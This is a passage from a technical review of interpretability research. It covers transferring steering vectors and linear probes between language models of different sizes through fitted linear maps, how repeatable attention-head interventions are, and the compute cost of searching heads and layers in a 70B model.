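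Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven of the tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. This fits the idea that, in large models, the whole hidden state is a safer choice than a few heads. But all seven are Llama or Qwen models, and the task vector experiments did not include Gemma 2 or OLMo 2.

### Moving a direction through a learned map

The hidden states of two models have different widths and use different coordinates, so a direction from one cannot simply be added to the other. Researchers run the same texts through both models and fit an affine map,

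h_B ≈ M·h_A + b

where h_A and h_B are the hidden states of models A and B for the same token. A steering vector is a difference between hidden states, so the constant b cancels and v becomes Mv in model B. (*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which maps vectors from small models to larger ones in the same family, adds the constant anyway. This adds the same extra vector to every concept's direction.)

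Transferring a probe from A to B requires a map in the opposite direction, from B to A. A matrix M′ maps a hidden state from B into A's coordinates, where the probe w can score it. The equivalent probe for B is therefore w multiplied by the transpose of M′. For example, suppose B is the same as A except that its first coordinate is ten times as large. The vector (1, 1) in A becomes (10, 1) in B for steering and (0.1, 1) for reading. The cosine similarity between the two is only 0.2.

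In the largest test so far, *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) moved a steering direction from Qwen3 1.7B into models with up to 235 billion parameters. The direction makes the model less likely to stop and recheck its work on mathematics problems. Vitenko built it with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one describes a hidden state in words and the other rebuilds the state from the description. At 35 points in one solution where the model was about to express doubt, he edited the description to predict the next step of the solution instead. The direction is the average change that these edits made to the rebuilt states.

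To move the direction into each larger model, he fitted a map on about 46,700 pairs of hidden states from layers at the same relative depth. He then added the mapped direction at paragraph breaks and tested it on 400 problems.

| Model | Layer (from 0) | Dose | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy, points | Tokens saved with a mapped random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 of 28 | 100% | 30.2% | −2.1 | no mapping |
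| Qwen3 8B | 26 of 36 | 75% | 31.9% | −0.1 | −6.6% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 34 of 48 | 75% | 30.2% | −0.6 | −7.2% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 67 of 94 | 150% | 35.1% | −0.8 | −3.5% |

(The two largest models use only about 3 and 22 billion of their parameters for each token. The random direction for the largest model comes from a test on different questions.)

The direction shortened answers in all three larger models, while random directions sent through the same maps made them longer. The reductions in length are similar across sizes partly because Vitenko picked the dose whose reduction was closest to the small model's, choosing among doses that did little harm to accuracy on a separate set of questions. The table therefore shows that the direction works in larger models, but not that they are equally easy to steer. The chosen dose differed from the small model's in every case and did not rise or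 fall steadily with size.

Accuracy was also near its maximum in the larger models, so these problems are a limited test of side effects. On 128 harder competition problems, accuracy fell by 7.0 points in the 1.7B model and by 3.2 to 5.6 points in the larger ones.

The exact layer may not have mattered much. In the 8B model, Vitenko found similar results from layer 22 to layer 30 (relative depths of 0.61 to 0.83), but layer 18 was too weak. Matching the small model's relative depth gives a layer well inside this range, while copying its layer number, 20, would have given one just outside it.

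Vitenko also built a difference-of-means direction directly in the 8B model, which saved 26.7% of tokens. The same kind of direction, built in the 1.7B model and mapped to the 8B model, saved 22.0%, about four fifths as much. Comparing these two directions measures the loss from mapping better than the main direction does, because every version of the main direction was built with the small model's autoencoder.

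Other studies have moved vectors between models closer in size. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved directions that change the language of the answer from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B to layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B, which are at almost the same relative depth (0.77 and 0.79). *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models, using a map fitted only on the matrices that turn hidden states into token scores. The mapped vectors usually had effects similar to those of the originals. Since Meta derived the 1B and 3B models from an 8B model, their hidden states may be unusually easy to match.

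### Reading a larger model with a small model's tools

Vitenko's autoencoder transferred to the larger models much less well than his steering direction did. He mapped each of their hidden states into the 1.7B model's coordinates, used the autoencoder to describe and reconstruct it, and mapped the result back. The reconstructions explained 33% of the variance in the 8B model's states and 39% in the 30B model's, compared with 63% in the 1.7B model's. He did not test the autoencoder on the 235B model.

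Most of the loss came from putting the hidden state into words. When Vitenko mapped the states into the small model's coordinates and back without describing them, the results still explained 58% and 69% of the variance. The descriptions contained little that was specific to the larger model. States rebuilt from descriptions of the small model's own states for the same text, then mapped to the larger model, explained 32% and 37%, almost as much as states rebuilt from descriptions of the larger model's states.

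Steering avoids this problem because it needs only the mapped direction, so neither half of the autoencoder has to run while the model answers. A linear probe would avoid it too. Vitenko tested whether differences between the small and large models' states correlated with differences in how likely the two models were to express doubt next. In the 8B model, projecting the mapped states onto the steering direction gave a correlation of 0.38, versus at most 0.19 for the descriptions.

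Sadeghi and Becker found that linear probes transferred better than steering vectors between their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They fitted the maps between models on neutral text, without labels for truthfulness or sentiment. The mapped probes kept 81% to 91% of the AUROC above chance that the target model's own probes achieved. The mapped difference of means kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the twelve were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance.

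Comparing these percentages also favours probes, because AUROC changes slowly when it is close to 1. If mapping lowers a probe's separation from d′ = 3 to d′ = 2, its AUROC drops from 0.983 to 0.921. The probe loses a third of its separation but keeps 87% of its above-chance score, whereas a steering vector that lost a third of its effect would score 67%. Sadeghi and Becker's models also differ little in size, so their results are more about transfer between families than from small models to large ones.

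A mapped vector may steer as well as one built in the target model. Agarwal tested all 20 ordered pairs of five models, according to the summary of *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026). Mapped vectors had an effect in 71% of cases and the models' own vectors in 68%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.14). These rates are based on the best steering strength for each pair and do not reflect the size of the effects.

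### Do head interventions repeat on new texts?

Before asking whether a head's importance carries over to another model, a researcher should check whether it carries over to new texts in the same model. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, tested this by making a small edit to every head, one at a time. The edit removed the part of the head's output that pointed along its own value vector for the current token. They measured how much each edit changed the model's prediction error on two separate sets of documents, then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists of effects.

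They also tested a score that requires no intervention, the cosine similarity between a head's output and its value vector. The last column shows how well this score predicted the effect of the edit.

| Model | Heads | Documents in each set | Repeatability of the effect | Correlation of cosine score and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 64 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
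| Pythia 410M | 384 | 64 | 0.53 | −0.03 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 32 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 32 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

Basavaraj and Kumar call an effect reliable if its repeatability is at least 0.6, and too noisy to interpret if it is below 0.3. The two larger Pythia models reach 0.6 with half as many documents, but Basavaraj and Kumar do not claim a trend with size. Repeatability falls slightly from 1.4B to 2.8B, and GPT-2 small has the highest repeatability.

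Even a repeatability of 0.63 leaves a lot of noise in a ranking. If the effects are roughly Gaussian, a head that is three standard deviations above average on one set of documents would be expected to be only about 1.9 above average on the other. More documents would help. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the repeatability R of a measurement with k times as much data from its current repeatability r:

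R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Pythia 2.8B would need about 170 documents in each set to reach 0.9, and Pythia 160M would need about 800. These estimates are rough because the formula is not designed for rank correlations.

The cosine score had a repeatability of at least 0.97 in every model, but in Pythia 2.8B it was unrelated to the effect of the edit. A shortlist based on activations can therefore stay the same across new sets of texts and still miss the heads where the edit has a large effect. Repeatability could be different for removing a whole head, or for measuring one behaviour instead of general prediction error.

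### A search in a 70B model

For truthfulness in Llama 3.1 8B, Sadeghi and Becker's best depths were 0.44 for reading and 0.31 for steering. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, these depths correspond to layers 35 and 25, which are reasonable places to start searching.

The candidates are 80 hidden states and 5,120 heads. Before recording activations, the researcher should check that the software divides them into heads correctly, because a mistake can put the heads in the wrong order without changing the length of the list of numbers. Basavaraj and Kumar checked this by rebuilding the head outputs from the attention weights and values and comparing them with what the model passed to its output matrix. In Pythia 160M, the relative error was 0.0002 with the correct layout and at least 1.39 when they scrambled it.

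The researcher then collects, say, 2,000 labelled texts, using 1,000 to train the probes, 500 to choose locations and 500 to report the final scores. All answers to the same question should go in the same group. Running each text through the model once records every candidate, so scanning the heads takes no more forward passes than scanning the layers. It also takes no more storage, because 5,120 heads with 128 numbers each and 80 hidden states with 8,192 numbers each both contain 655,360 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, saving one token per text takes about 2.6 GB for each scan.

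To check whether the best score could be luck, the researcher shuffles the labels 200 times and repeats the whole scan each time. This requires many more probes but no more forward passes. The researcher then computes the final scores of the best head and the best layer on the 500 unused texts.

| | Layer scan | Full head scan |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 80 | 5,120 |
| Forward passes to record activations | 2,000 | the same 2,000 |
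| Probes with the real labels | 80 | 5,120 |
| Probes with shuffled labels | 16,000 | 1,024,000 |
| Forward passes to patch each location in 100 pairs of texts | 8,000 | 512,000 |

(The last row leaves out a few hundred passes to record the original and unpatched runs.)

Knowing the small model's best depth can save a lot of computation when steering a larger model, because each combination of layer and dose has to be run separately. Testing five doses at all 80 layers on 100 prompts takes 40,000 forward passes if the researcher only scores the next token. If the small model's best depth corresponds to layer 25, testing ten layers around it takes 5,000. Generating 200 tokens for each prompt requires a pass per token, which raises even the smaller search to about a million passes. The researcher should set each dose relative to the norm of the hidden state, choose the layer and dose on one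 set of prompts, and report the result on another.

Patching every head takes a lot of compute but is feasible. In models with 13 billion parameters or more, Da Silva and colleagues needed about four GPU-hours per task to create a function vector, which includes measuring the heads' causal effects. It takes less compute to estimate all the effects with attribution patching (200 forward and 100 backward passes for 100 pairs) and then patch the top 50 heads individually (another 5,000 passes). The researcher should repeat those 50 tests on new pairs and include random heads from the same layers for comparison.
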